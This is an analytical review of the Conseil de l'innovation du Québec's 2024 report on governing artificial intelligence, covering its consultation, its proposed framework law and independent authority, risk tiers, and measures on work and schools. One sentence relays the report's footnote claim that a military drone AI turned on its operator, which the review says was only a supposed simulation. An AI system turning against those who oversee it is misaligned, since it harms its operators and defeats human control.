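# "Prêt pour l'IA" (2024): what the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec found and recommended on artificial intelligence

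## Where the report came from and how it saw AI's promise and risks

*Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI") is a report on how the Canadian province of Quebec should govern artificial intelligence. Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte and Réjean Roy wrote it for the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Council), which the Quebec government set up to advise it on innovation. The Council gave the report to the province's economy ministry in January 2024 and published it on 5 February. The report exists only in French and contains 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. The first two priority recommendations call for a Quebec law on AI and an independent authority to apply it.

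### The Council and its mandate

The Gouvernement du Québec (2020) announced the Council's creation on 10 December 2020 in *Québec se dote d'un Conseil de l'innovation pour accompagner les entreprises*, though the Council's recent documents date it to 2021. The same release named Luc Sirois its director general and Quebec's "innovateur en chef", or chief innovator. Most of the Council's work concerns business. It measures how firms innovate, trains the advisers who help them, and proposes changes to research tax credits. It has no regulatory powers and has close ties to the government. On its English-language page, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec describes its members as "acting primarily as an advisory committee" to the minister. The Council's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026) lists an assistant deputy minister from the economy ministry as an observer on its board.

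That document dates from March 2026, and the Council published *Accélérer le Québec innovant* (2026) in May, so it was still active under Sirois more than two years after the AI report. The government has since changed, and the Gouvernement du Québec's *Conseil des ministres* page now lists Paul St-Pierre Plamondon as premier. The spring documents don't show whether his cabinet will keep the Council.

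The Council received its AI mandate in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT launched. On 12 April, AI specialists met elected members from several parties. On 27 April, the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, asked the Council to run a "réflexion collective" (collective reflection) to define the issues AI raises, so that people would develop and use it ethically and responsibly. In *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, the Gouvernement du Québec (2023) said it would make the contributions public and that recommendations might come that autumn. It did not promise to adopt any of them, and Fitzgibbon said only that the government would decide on next steps after the consultation.

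### Who took part, and what that can show

The Council and the ministry chose six themes together:

- the governance framework for AI
- public investment in research and the private sector
- the state's own use of AI
- work and employment
- other effects on society (democracy, the environment, arts and culture)
- Quebec's role in international rule-making

Fifteen co-leads, two or three to a theme, ran the working groups and settled the recommendations with the Council, which described the process in its *Rapport d'activités final* (2024). Éric Gingras of the Centrale des syndicats du Québec, a union federation, co-led the group on work. Sophie Larivière-Mantha, president of the engineers' professional order, co-led the one on governance. Other co-leads included Valérie Pisano of the research institute Mila, Luc Vinet of the research consortium IVADO and Rémi Quirion of the province's research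 funds. These three came from organisations with relevant expertise but also a stake in public research money, and they helped shape a report that asks for more of it.

The co-leads and the Council then invited close to 250 people from industry, the public service, non-profits and elsewhere for their technical or social expertise. More than 25 meetings and workshops took place between May and October 2023. Everyone else could answer an online questionnaire, open from 8 June to 14 July.

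The Council received 601 responses to the questionnaire and kept 422, after removing duplicates, incomplete forms and false names. Its *Analyse des contributions publiques* (2023) reported that 89% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 34% of the general population. About 29% called themselves AI specialists, and another 53% claimed expertise in some other field. Responses surged after SODEC, the province's cultural funding agency, passed the call on to its network. Among respondents, 68% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives within five years, and 21% expected a negative one. These figures reflect the views of an educated and unusually interested group. The Council wrote that the sample was not representative and that it had wanted informed arguments more than a measure of opinion.

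The exercise worked reasonably well as a way of collecting arguments. Some respondents feared that regulation would drive jobs to places with looser rules and burden small organisations most. Others doubted that the government could build and keep the skills to audit AI systems. One minority wanted a general moratorium, and another wanted the state to stay out entirely. When asked which approach the government should favour, 34.8% chose legal liability for AI applications, 14.5% chose audits, and 14.2% chose standards and certification, though many added that these could be combined. Between 78% and 82% were comfortable with heavy use of AI in transport, energy and natural resources, compared with 36% to 56% for education, the media, the arts, immigration and justice.

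The public forum of 2 November 2023 added less than its headline figure suggests. The Council's activity report says that more than 1,500 people took part in the exchanges, but elsewhere it says that nearly 1,500 registered and about 250 came in person. The working groups had already drafted preliminary recommendations, which experts presented and the audience could question or comment on. The day opened with a fable that ChatGPT wrote from a prompt in which a fox argued for not interfering with technology and an owl argued for caution, and the moral favoured caution.

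In the final report, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy are less careful than the Council's analysts had been. They write that their four objectives for governing AI "reflètent les valeurs des Québécois" (reflect Quebecers' values), as the participants expressed them, and they treat the scale of participation as a sign that Quebecers want to help write the rules. The participants were invited experts and self-selected volunteers, so their responses can't establish either point. The consultation does support the narrower conclusion that informed people from many sectors wanted the government to act soon. Between 80% and 85% of questionnaire respondents rated almost every proposed government action as urgent or very urgent.

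### The promise: strong research, slow adoption

The economic case begins with Quebec's position at the end of 2023. The British company Tortoise's index ranked the province seventh in the world for AI, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also place it fifth for AI research, ahead of Britain and Germany. They count nearly 475 companies developing AI applications, about 120 specialised service firms and more than 80 research and technology-transfer institutions. More than twenty technology giants, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had opened AI laboratories there. Public money had helped, with about C$800 million from Quebec since 2017 and another C$500 million from the federal government.

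For future gains, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy rely on a March 2022 projection by the consultancy PwC of what would happen if Quebec adopted AI on a large scale. Productivity in Quebec's organisations could rise by 12% by 2035, which could bring GDP growth of 15%. The projection predates the public release of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound), so the figures don't account for the technology that prompted the consultation. They also depend on adoption going well. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy write that the results "démontrent" (demonstrate) these gains, but that verb is strong for a conditional estimate made thirteen years ahead.

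Adoption was the weak point. "Prêt pour l'IA" acknowledges that Quebec firms were already slow to adopt digital tools, and warns that the province would lose competitiveness and investment if it kept falling behind. A high research ranking doesn't fix that by itself, so a report on governing AI also spends much of its length on training, data and support for business.

### The risks: present harms and expert warnings

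"Prêt pour l'IA" also lists many harms. People may not know whether they are talking to a machine, or why a system decided against them. Algorithms can discriminate, and companies train models on personal information. Other harms include disinformation, deepfakes, cyberattacks, self-driving car accidents, military uses, job losses and the concentration of power in a few large firms.

An annex gives examples of AI's risks. In the Netherlands, the tax administration's use of an algorithm led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families, many of them immigrant or poor. A researcher at the Université du Québec à Montréal used AI to build a fake news site in two hours for two dollars. The evidence is uneven, though. One footnote reports as fact that an American military drone turned on its operator, but the newspaper article it cites was about a supposed simulation. The annex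 also says AI systems cannot reason, or work out whether "it" in a sentence about a doll and a box means the doll or the box. That claim was doubtful in January 2024 and is wrong about the models of 2026.

The last risk the annex discusses is human extinction. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy attribute this fear to "certains experts", including the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worry that a general AI with badly aligned values could destroy or enslave humanity. They neither endorse nor dismiss the prediction. Expert warnings are more important at the front of the report, which uses them to explain why the government should act now. In March 2023, Bengio and many other researchers and executives asked for a pause of at least six months in the development of advanced AI systems. In October, a second group that also included Bengio called for robust governance measures without delay.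 The Council followed the October appeal more than the March one, since none of its 12 priorities is a pause.

"Prêt pour l'IA" bases its main argument for legislating on how governments handled earlier digital technology. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy write that governments took a wait-and-see and even permissive approach. They quote Françoise Bertrand of Canada's broadcasting regulator, who said in 1999 that regulating new media would not serve the aims of the country's broadcasting law. The results, in their account, were mass exploitation of personal data, the collapse of traditional media, and more online harassment and disinformation. This is plausible, but they assert it more than they show it, and at that point they offer nothing to separate damage that rules would have prevented from damage the technology would have done anyway. In the executive summary, the claim becomes that years of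 laissez-faire have done harm in AI itself, through disinformation, discrimination and surveillance.

"Prêt pour l'IA" says that most uses of AI raise few problems and that rules should focus on the riskiest. It uses examples from health care to show that the sector alone doesn't determine the risk. Inferring from screenshots whether a worker is mentally ill is very risky, while using AI to plan staff schedules is much less so. Throughout the report, "responsible" AI means AI whose makers respect a set of values (human rights, fairness, privacy) at each stage of a system's life, so a worthy purpose isn't enough to make a system responsible.

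### Two parts and twelve priorities

The report has two parts. The first, a single chapter, deals with governing AI through law. The second has four chapters on preparing society: adapting institutions, educating the population, supporting research and business, and making the state a model user. A short conclusion adds the last priority. The full list, in brief:

| No. | What the Council recommends |
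|---|---|
| RP-1 | Start work on a framework law for AI (a statute of principles and powers, with the details left to regulations) |
| RP-2 | Entrust the law to an authority independent of the executive |
| RP-3 | Revise labour law and social policy to take account of AI |
| RP-4 | Teach digital and AI literacy from kindergarten to university |
| RP-5 | Train the trainers who will bring workers and organisations up to date |
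| RP-6 | Invest significantly in AI research, especially in the humanities and social sciences |
| RP-7 | Help firms develop and sell tools that make AI safer or certify it |
| RP-8 | Increase computing power and back an international "CERN" for AI with a Quebec branch |
| RP-9 | Support a bank of Quebec cultural data in French and Indigenous languages |
| RP-10 | Draw up a national strategy for sharing data between sectors |
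| RP-11 | Fund strategic AI projects in public bodies and municipalities |
| RP-12 | Create a transitional steering committee on AI governance |

Anyone citing these by number should use the list in the report's first annex, because a slip in chapter 1 prints the labour-law recommendation under RP-1. (The Council itself has since got the total wrong: its 2026 impact report speaks of 27 complementary recommendations.)

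The 12 priorities seem to reflect both halves of the mandate, regulation and economic development, rather than governance alone. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy say they chose the measures that would be decisive for a solid governance framework, but five of the 12 come from the chapter on research and business. A cultural data bank or more computing power might be worth having even if it did nothing for governance.

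### Alarm, confidence and two verbs

The tone also changes between those halves, from alarm to confidence. The executive summary opens with experts who "tirent la sonnette d'alarme" (are sounding the alarm), and the next chapter describes the technology giants as being in a "course effrénée" (frantic race). By contrast, the first section on governance is titled "Encadrer et innover vont de pair" (regulating and innovating go together), and the summary twice capitalizes "ET" (and) in promising both protection for the public and support for innovation.

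The reasoning is that firms invest more readily when they know the rules, and that people accept technology they trust. This is reasonable but incomplete. "Prêt pour l'IA" also says that structuring governance around responsible AI, "loin de nuire aux organisations" (far from harming organisations), will let them grow, but it gives no figure there for what compliance might cost a small company, a concern some questionnaire respondents had raised. It closes by quoting Bengio that "nous n'avons pas à choisir" (we do not have to choose) between progress, safety and democratic participation. The conclusion adds the condition that things must be done well, but the executive summary, the part a minister is most likely to read, omits it.

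Six of the 12 priorities in "Prêt pour l'IA" call for urgent action, using phrases such as "sans tarder" (without delay), "rapidement" or "dès maintenant" (right now). Only the steering committee has a deadline, three months from the report's delivery.

The verbs are a better guide to what the Council wanted first. It fairly consistently "recommande" its priorities and "encourage" the government to take up the complementary measures. The difference matters most in the chapter on social change, which has eight complementary recommendations and one priority, on labour law. The measures introduced with "recommande" include nothing specifically on elections or the environment, and only the data bank on culture.

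## A framework law, an independent authority and a committee to start the work

The Council's plan for legislation has three steps. A transitional steering committee would start the work (RP-12, which the report lists last of the three). That work would lead to a framework law (RP-1), which an independent authority would apply (RP-2). Four complementary recommendations add objectives for the whole framework (RC-1), transparency as a guiding principle (RC-2), a standing forum for public discussion (RC-3) and training for officials (RC-4).

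### Where existing law falls short

Human rights law, civil liability, administrative law and the federal and provincial privacy statutes already applied to AI in Quebec, but the province had no general statute on it. *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'IA* (2023), the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's survey of the rules in force that October, called them "fragmenté et parcellaire" (fragmented and piecemeal).

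Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy begin with the difficulty of proving that an algorithm has discriminated. Suppose a bank's software rejects far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. A rejected applicant already has a right to equal treatment, but must show that the bank breached it, and usually can't see how the software reached its answer. The law doesn't clearly set out how to prove such a claim, what remedies the victim can seek or how to repair the harm. It is also unclear who is liable for a mistake when one company builds a system, another sells it and a clinic uses it, or what a professional who relies on the system owes the client. Generative models also raise a copyright problem, because they learn from enormous amounts of work whose creators never consented.

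A Quebec law could do little about copyright, which is a federal matter in Canada, so the Council asks the province to work with Ottawa on it. Quebec could change the rules on proof and liability, but surprisingly, the outline of the law contains no rule on either. For example, it doesn't shift the burden of proof to the company that holds the evidence. Later regulations or amendments to other statutes might add such rules, but the law as outlined wouldn't by itself close the gaps that justify it.

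### What the law would contain

*Prêt pour l'IA* recommends in RP-1 that the government start the work that will lead to a framework law, but sets no date for a bill. The law would set out principles for public bodies and companies and guide how existing rules are interpreted. Regulations would then add detailed duties, sector by sector, and eventually penalties.

The main source for the principles is the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which experts and citizens drew up in 2017 and 2018. Its ten principles are well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Participants in the consultation generally wanted the law to draw heavily on the declaration, which is voluntary. A speaker for the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy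 regulator, told federal parliamentarians that this voluntary approach had shown its limits and that Quebec needed at least a framework law with principles, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy add that civil servants and companies find the declaration hard to put into practice.

The main task in drafting is to turn words like "prudence" into duties that an inspector could check. The report includes one partial precedent, a prototype code of ethics written by researchers and Quebec's professional orders. It uses the declaration's principles to propose specific amendments to the codes that bind health and human-relations professionals.

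Transparency is the only principle that the Council partly develops into a legal rule. Under RC-2 it would be one of the law's guiding principles, and it could become a right to know, which would entitle anyone receiving a service from a public body or a company to be told explicitly that they are dealing with an AI system. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also favour compulsory labels on AI-generated content to counter deepfakes. A right to know is easy to grant and understand, but it wouldn't help the rejected bank applicant much because it wouldn't explain the software's decision.

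The law would apply to public bodies, companies and individuals that develop, distribute or use AI. This is much wider than the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the federal government had proposed in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. According to *Ready for AI*, a commentary by the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, the federal act would have applied only to private organisations engaged in international or interprovincial trade. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy treat this difference as an argument for a purely Quebec law. The argument is good for public bodies, since the Dutch benefits scandal in their annex involved a government system. They don't explain what duties individuals would have. Presumably, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe shouldn't have any.

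### Whether a province can legislate on AI

The constitutional argument is in a footnote and rests on one scholar, Benoît Pelletier. In his view, Ottawa can regulate AI through its power over international and interprovincial trade, which the courts have limited, and Quebec can do so through its exclusive powers over property, civil rights and local or private matters. Pelletier thought that Quebec should use those powers fully. This is a reasonable case that the province may act, but the footnote doesn't address conflicts between federal and provincial rules, which matter for a model that a California company sells across Canada. In Canadian law a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting provincial one, so Quebec's drafters would always need to take federal legislation into account.

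The Council asks for a law compatible with federal and international rules, partly through shared technical standards from bodies such as ISO, so that Quebec doesn't create trade barriers or drive away investment. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy add that Quebec can go beyond outside rules but shouldn't contradict them. However, a foreign company may see a stricter rule as a trade barrier, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy give no example of how far Quebec could safely go.

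### Sorting AI by risk

Because AI turns up in every sector, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy would regulate what people do with it more than the technology itself. Like the drafters of the European Union's AI Act, they propose four levels of risk. Four of their own examples show how the scheme would work:

| Use of AI | Level of risk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a table at a restaurant | Minimal or none | No specific control |
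| Answering customers' questions online | Limited | The company must tell customers that they are talking to a machine |
| Biometric identification in health care | High | Binding rules |
| Surveillance of a population | Unacceptable | A ban |

The booking tool is easy to classify as low risk, because the worst likely outcome is a lost restaurant reservation. The chatbot could mislead people about who is answering them, but a notice telling them it is an AI would mostly prevent that. Biometric identification in a hospital needs more than a notice, because it could expose sensitive data or attach the wrong record to a patient. No safeguard would make surveillance of a population acceptable, because it conflicts with the values behind the framework.

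The same software can fall into different risk levels depending on how it is used. Software that matches patients' faces to their files in a hospital is high-risk, but the law bans the authorities from using the same software to track everyone who crosses a public square. A shop's chatbot needs only a notice, but it would probably count as high-risk if a clinic let it diagnose patients, because Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy say elsewhere in the report that diagnosis by generative AI carries high risks.

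*Prêt pour l'IA* acknowledges that sorting AI systems by risk will be hard, because nobody can foresee every risk and the known ones are difficult to rank. It says the whole framework depends on doing this well, but leaves open who would classify a new product. A company that classified its own would have an interest in rating its risk as "limited". Audits, which the report describes in a box, could help, but the government would still have to decide who may carry them out, when the law requires them and which standards apply.

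### The exception for foundation models

The scheme doesn't work for foundation models such as GPT-3, LLaMA and DALL-E, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. One such model could power the booking tool, the shop's chatbot and the clinic's diagnostic assistant. Its developer can't say which level it belongs to, because that depends on how customers use it, and those customers may not exist yet. If the law regulated only the uses, each clinic or shop would have to deal with flaws that only the developer could find or repair.

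Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy see the problem but address it only in one box, where they write that caution "pourrait" (could) call for specific rules on these systems, and on any future general AI, "afin d'éviter une perte de contrôle" (to avoid a loss of control). The box contains no explanation of how control might be lost, no threshold for deciding which models are powerful enough to count, and no duty for their developers, such as testing before release. Neither RP-1 nor any of the chapter's four complementary recommendations mentions the exception. In the box's footnote, they also confuse a model's size with the size of its training data, giving GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as an example of a vast dataset.

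This is the weakest part of the chapter, since ChatGPT runs on a foundation model. A government that followed the recommendations closely could regulate hospital cameras in detail and still have no plan for the most capable systems. The chapter does cite the federal voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which was written for such systems, as a possible source of principles.

### An authority at the centre of a network

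The independent authority's tasks would include inspecting organisations, certifying systems, handling complaints, imposing administrative penalties and drafting regulations. It would also follow technical developments, educate the public and help organisations comply. The Council suggests that the authority set up regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test a product on a small scale, under supervision and with some rules suspended.

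The chapter's main reason for making the authority independent is speed, because the authority could then reclassify a system as it became more capable without waiting for ministers or the legislature. A stronger reason is missing from the chapter: the Quebec government funds AI heavily and hopes to attract more companies, so a ministry that policed those companies would have a conflict of interest.

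Two existing bodies serve as models. Quebec already delegates broad powers to an expert regulator in the financial sector, the Autorité des marchés financiers, which applies many statutes and can make rules under several of them. The Office des professions oversees the professional system under the Code des professions, itself a framework law that works with 25 more specific statutes. The Office is closer to what the Council wants for AI, because the orders of engineers, nurses and other professions do much of the daily regulating under its supervision.

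The Council calls its version network governance. The AI authority would coordinate the privacy, human rights, consumer protection and financial regulators, each of which would keep its own field. It would help them update their rules and investigate cases involving AI. This makes sense, since a financial regulator understands lending better than a new AI agency would. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy list 17 bodies that had begun work on AI and could join. But they suggest that the authority might "diriger" (direct) the other regulators' efforts on AI. That would be difficult because the list includes the auditor general, the ombudsman and Élections Québec, which answer to the National Assembly. It also includes the federal privacy commissioner, whom Quebec can't direct.

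The report also leaves open whether the authority would be new, like the agency Spain created in August 2023, or an existing regulator with a larger mandate, as France was considering for its data protection commission. It gives no budget. It is unclear whether the authority could adopt regulations or only draft them for ministers to approve. RP-2 mentions recommending and drawing up regulations, while the chapter refers to delegating regulatory power "en partie du moins" (at least in part).

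Since unelected officials would hold these powers, the Council proposes several democratic checks. The authority would consult the public and the AI sector on every draft regulation, and the law could require a periodic review of the authority's mandate. RC-3 adds a permanent forum for AI companies, researchers, regulators and civil society. It is modelled on the forum of Quebec's health and welfare commissioner, in which 18 citizens and nine experts serve three-year terms and meet three to five times a year. The new authority might run the AI forum, which would be a design problem because the authority would be organising the discussion that is supposed to keep it in line with public expectations. To involve elected members, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest assigning AI to a parliamentary committee or copying the British all-party group on AI. RC-4 calls for training provincial and municipal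 officials and regulators' staff.

### Support and objections

The Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), one of Quebec's large union federations, welcomed the report on the day it came out. Its president, Caroline Senneville, said in the CSN statement that legislation was now imperative, on the condition that unions take part in decisions about applying the law, because workers are the first people affected. This was a fairly warm reception, given that an affiliated teachers' federation had called for a moratorium on AI development the previous spring. The Council also wanted workers involved in drafting the law, but neither RP-2 nor RC-3 guarantees unions a seat.

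In an article for IRPP, a Montreal policy institute, commentators also welcomed the idea but warned Quebec not to repeat the federal bill's shortcomings or add new ones. They pointed to Ottawa's consultation on its generative AI code, which critics had attacked for its lack of transparency. The Council has a good answer to this concern, since it had run a public consultation and wanted another on the law itself.

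Lawyers worried more about overlapping rules. BLG called the Council's approach "especially praiseworthy" for its rigour but predicted that another bill would create "interoperability challenges" with drafts under study elsewhere. Obvia (2024), a Quebec research observatory on AI's effects on society that had taken part in the consultation, made a similar point in March, saying that the province would have to take account of norms adopted abroad to stay attractive and competitive. The Council's call for harmonisation addresses this concern in principle, though companies would still have to learn one more set of rules.

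For small companies, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy propose penalties scaled to a firm's size and public help with compliance. They concede that many of these companies already struggle with the province's newer privacy rules. They also borrow the business scholar Michael Porter's argument that well-designed rules can push companies to innovate. His example is Dutch flower growers, who responded to limits on chemicals by moving to closed greenhouse systems that needed less fertiliser and pesticide. The example shows that regulation can have this effect, but it is weak evidence that a 20-person software company would benefit overall.

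A witness raised a more basic objection before the House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics in Ottawa on 26 November 2025, arguing that in law it is often wiser to go slowly (ETHI, 2025). The witness noted that Quebec had taken five years to amend its privacy law after the EU adopted its data protection regulation, and that the EU had already begun to retreat from parts of its AI Act. In the English version on openparliament.ca, the witness also urged legislators to find the gaps in current law before imposing new requirements. The witness was discussing federal bills like C-27, but the advice applies to Quebec too. The Council had surveyed existing law, which was the first half of what the witness wanted, but it hadn't shown which new rule would close which gap.

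### What happened to the bill and the committee

The Council's deadline for setting up the steering committee was spring 2024. The committee's main job would be to draw up an action plan with a timetable, naming who should carry out each recommendation. It could also explore some measures before the full framework was ready. It isn't clear whether the government created the committee.

Ministers' early statements were encouraging but vague. Senneville said she agreed with Fitzgibbon, the economy minister, on the need for governance based on trust. By her account, the government wished to entrust a future law to an independent authority, which falls short of a commitment to table a bill. On 29 February 2024 the Gouvernement du Québec (2024) announced the "premières intentions" (first intentions) of Éric Caire, the digital minister, which dealt with AI in public administration. In June he signed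 an order, issued by the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2024), with principles for public bodies. It did not cover private companies, so it was no substitute for the law in RP-1.

BLG (2024) noted in August that Quebec still had no specific bill on AI. Hackfest's *Élection québécoise 2026* (2026), a cybersecurity group's comparison of party platforms, reports that Québec solidaire promised an AI framework based on transparency, privacy and copyright, but no agency to enforce it. The party would have had little reason to promise this if a general AI law already existed, so Quebec probably went into the election of 5 October 2026 without one, although the government may have tabled a bill that never passed.

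Bill C-27, the federal legislation that Quebec was supposed to fit its own law around, died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. That June, the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, ruled out bringing the old AI law back wholesale (Hemmadi, 2025, *Liberals won't reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*). He said Ottawa was working on an updated regulatory framework and that new rules would deal with copyright. Canada's new national AI strategy followed in 2026. *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* (2026), an opinion article on the Quebec legal news site Droit-inc, criticized it as a structure without a regulatory framework. In July, the federal government was planning a digital regulator with broad powers over online safety and privacy, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Un nouveau organisme chapeautera la nouvelle législation sur le numérique* (2026).

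These changes strengthen the case for a Quebec law in one way, because C-27 no longer offers even partial coverage of private companies. But they also make the law harder to design, because its drafters would have no federal AI act to harmonise with and might have to fit the provincial authority around a federal regulator whose powers could overlap.

François Legault resigned as premier in April 2026 and Christine Fréchette replaced him (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, 2026, *Coups d'œil parlementaires*). The Parti Québécois took power after the October election. According to Hackfest, the party's platform promised more resources for the Commission d'accès à l'information. That would help one likely member of the Council's network but would not create the authority to coordinate it. By early November the new government was dismantling the digital ministry that Caire had led, according to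 *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Boudreau, 2026). Any AI bill still before the previous legislature would have died when the election was called, so the new government would have to introduce its own.

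## Preparing workers, schools, elections and culture

Chapters 2 and 3 of *Prêt pour l'IA* deal with everyone affected by AI systems, while the framework law would govern the people who build, sell or use them. The chapters contain three priorities, on labour law (RP-3), teaching (RP-4) and trainers (RP-5), and eleven complementary recommendations. Most of the eleven call for study, support or coordination, so a government could claim to follow them without changing much. The table offers a stricter test for each.

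| No. | What the Council encourages | What would count as done |
|---|---|---|
| RC-5 | Carry out the recommendations of a report on algorithmic management by the CEST, Quebec's science ethics commission | A public answer to each recommendation, and new rules where needed |
| RC-6 | Create a forum on AI and work for employers, unions and others | A formal mandate and regular published work |
| RC-7 | Strengthen Élections Québec's capacity on AI, with an expert committee to support it | New money or staff, and a working committee |
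| RC-8 | Use every lever, including legislation, to make francophone and Indigenous works easier to find on platforms | Binding rules in force |
| RC-9 | Work with Ottawa to speed up copyright reform | A federal rule requiring artists' consent |
| RC-10 | Encourage research on AI's environmental effects and on AI that needs less data and energy | Funded research programmes |
| RC-11 | Support international work on measuring AI's environmental footprint | Quebec experts taking part, and organisations using the measures |
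| RC-12 | Help organisations use AI for environmental ends and reduce its footprint | Support programmes with measured results |
| RC-13 | Support a framework of AI skills, with versions for each sector | Frameworks that schools and professional orders use |
| RC-14 | Put digital and AI literacy into the new adult education policy | A revised policy with explicit goals |
| RC-15 | Map the AI courses on offer | A public directory that someone keeps current |

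### Work

The argument for RP-3 starts with people who keep their jobs. Employers can use AI for algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks to staff, monitors them or rates them. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy warn that without clear limits this can lead to "microsurveillance". Workers may also lose skills and autonomy. Someone who always accepts a system's answers gets less practice at spotting wrong ones, and may be tempted to leave both the decision and the responsibility for it to the machine.

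The uncertainty over who is liable for an AI system's mistakes also affects the employees who rely on it. Labour law could settle some questions, such as whether an employer may discipline someone for overriding the software, but Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy don't discuss this. They expect the professional orders to play a key role in setting standards.

"Prêt pour l'IA" cites widely varying figures on job losses. The World Economic Forum puts 2% of the world's jobs at risk of disappearing by 2027, and the International Labour Organization counts about 5.5% of jobs in rich countries as potentially affected. "Prêt pour l'IA" also says that, according to Goldman Sachs, AI could fully automate a quarter of jobs in the United States and Europe. This seems to be a misreading, because the bank estimated that AI could do up to a quarter of current work, spread over many jobs. None of these figures is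 a forecast for Quebec. As a more hopeful example, "Prêt pour l'IA" describes how accountants feared Microsoft Excel in the 1980s but ended up offering more services. That may be true of accountants, but the example leaves out the clerks who used to do the calculations.

RP-3 also calls for rethinking the social safety net, because some people will lose their occupation and be unable to train for another. This could be the most important part of the chapter if the larger estimates are right, but it is also the least developed. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy propose no specific benefit or budget. Employment insurance is a federal programme, so Quebec would have to act mainly through social assistance and retraining.

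RC-6 would give workers a voice through the Commission des partenaires du marché du travail (CPMT), which advises the government on employment and had just set up a hub of expertise on the digital transition. The government would turn the hub into a forum that assesses AI's effects on jobs, develops strategies to limit the harm and produces tools for workplaces. In its file on this theme, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2024) lists contributors from the CSN, the employers' council and the CPMT itself, including its president, Jean Lortie. This range of contributors gives the idea some credibility, though the CPMT stood to gain a mandate from it. The forum would be limited to discussion and advice, and RC-6 would not oblige employers to talk to staff before installing new software.

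Quebec has since consulted on AI at work and published guidance, but it probably hasn't changed the law. The ministère du Travail's *Le ministre du Travail lance une consultation* announced a consultation that covered how labour law should govern AI and was open until April 2025. The answers were to feed into work on changing those laws, which is close to what the Council wanted. However, the ministry left employment and labour shortages out of its consultation document because they fall outside its mission, so the consultation had little to offer people who lose their jobs to AI.

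According to the law firm Lavery, in October 2025 the ministry asked the Comité consultatif du travail et de la main-d'œuvre (CCTM), a committee of employers and unions, for a common position on how to consult staff about AI, on ethics and transparency in personnel decisions, and on new health and safety risks. The committee's opinion became public on 29 April 2026. It covered some of the work that the Council had intended for the CPMT, but through a single consultation rather than a permanent forum.

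The CCTM's opinion included a section on a workplace guide, and the ministère du Travail published one the same year. *Intégration responsable de l’intelligence artificielle en milieu de travail* (2026) covers AI systems from planning to retirement. It suggests that employers name a person or committee to deal with AI, consult workers early and write down who is responsible for what. The guide describes its advice as "repères généraux" (general pointers) and restates employers' existing duties under Quebec's human rights charter and its privacy, labour standards and workplace safety laws. It is useful for managers who want to do the right thing, but it gives workers no new rights.

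Unions were still asking for such rights that autumn. *L'intelligence collective face à l'intelligence artificielle* (Veillette, 2026) reported on two days of discussion at the Fédération des travailleurs et travailleuses du Québec, another large union federation. The federation's secretary general wanted workers and their unions to be informed and consulted about the introduction of AI, and also to be able to negotiate over it.

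There is one sign of activity on social policy. In April 2026, the employment ministry answered an access-to-information request about AI and job losses but withheld a document because it concerned a decision still in progress (Ahua, 2026). It did not say what the decision was. The ministry did release a general discussion paper, which it had written before the Council's consultation began and updated in March 2024.

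It is hard to credit the Council with much of this. The clearest link is *L'IA au travail* (2025), a brief to the labour consultation in which the Commission d'accès à l'information, the privacy regulator, mentions its part in the work behind *Prêt pour l'IA*. But the brief is a submission to the government rather than a government measure, and the ministry based its guide on OECD principles. Researchers outside the CPMT have also begun to assess AI's effects on work. Obvia (2026) worked with eleven union organisations to survey 4,595 unionised workers in the second half of 2025. The sample is large but excludes non-union workers, who have nobody to negotiate for them.

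### Schools and training

Many workers will need new skills whatever happens to labour law. According to chapter 3, Quebec had 330,000 information technology workers in 2022, 27% more than two years earlier. Only about 2,200 worked directly in AI or closely related fields. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy partly attribute the growth to some 10,000 students entering the workforce each year, but they would account for only about 20,000 of the roughly 70,000 workers added over those two years. The rest must have come in other ways, such as by immigrating or changing careers, which supports the Council's emphasis on training adults.

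The public was only beginning to use generative AI. In a February 2023 Léger poll, 17% of Quebecers said they were familiar or very familiar with tools like ChatGPT. That November, KPMG found that 26% of Quebec workers used generative AI at work. The polls used different questions and covered different groups, so they don't measure growth. Both are now too old to guide policy.

Under recommendation RP-4, the government would adapt teaching programmes from kindergarten to university as soon as possible, so that students learn to use AI effectively and think critically about it. Young children would learn to ask questions about AI and use AI-powered toys sensibly. Secondary students would learn the basic concepts and how AI systems can exploit their cognitive biases. Colleges and universities would also teach AI to students outside science and engineering. The government sets the school curriculum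 but has less control over universities, which largely design their own courses.

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy want to base the new programmes on a framework of AI skills (RC-13) that didn't exist at the time, which could also delay them. The province's 2019 framework for digital skills mentions AI only briefly, and the 2016 framework for nurses doesn't contain the words "digital", "technology" or "AI". The Montreal hospital centre CHUM needed 18 months to develop a framework for AI in health care alone, so a general framework followed by one for each sector could take years. The Council treated the programmes as an urgent priority but ranked the framework below them.

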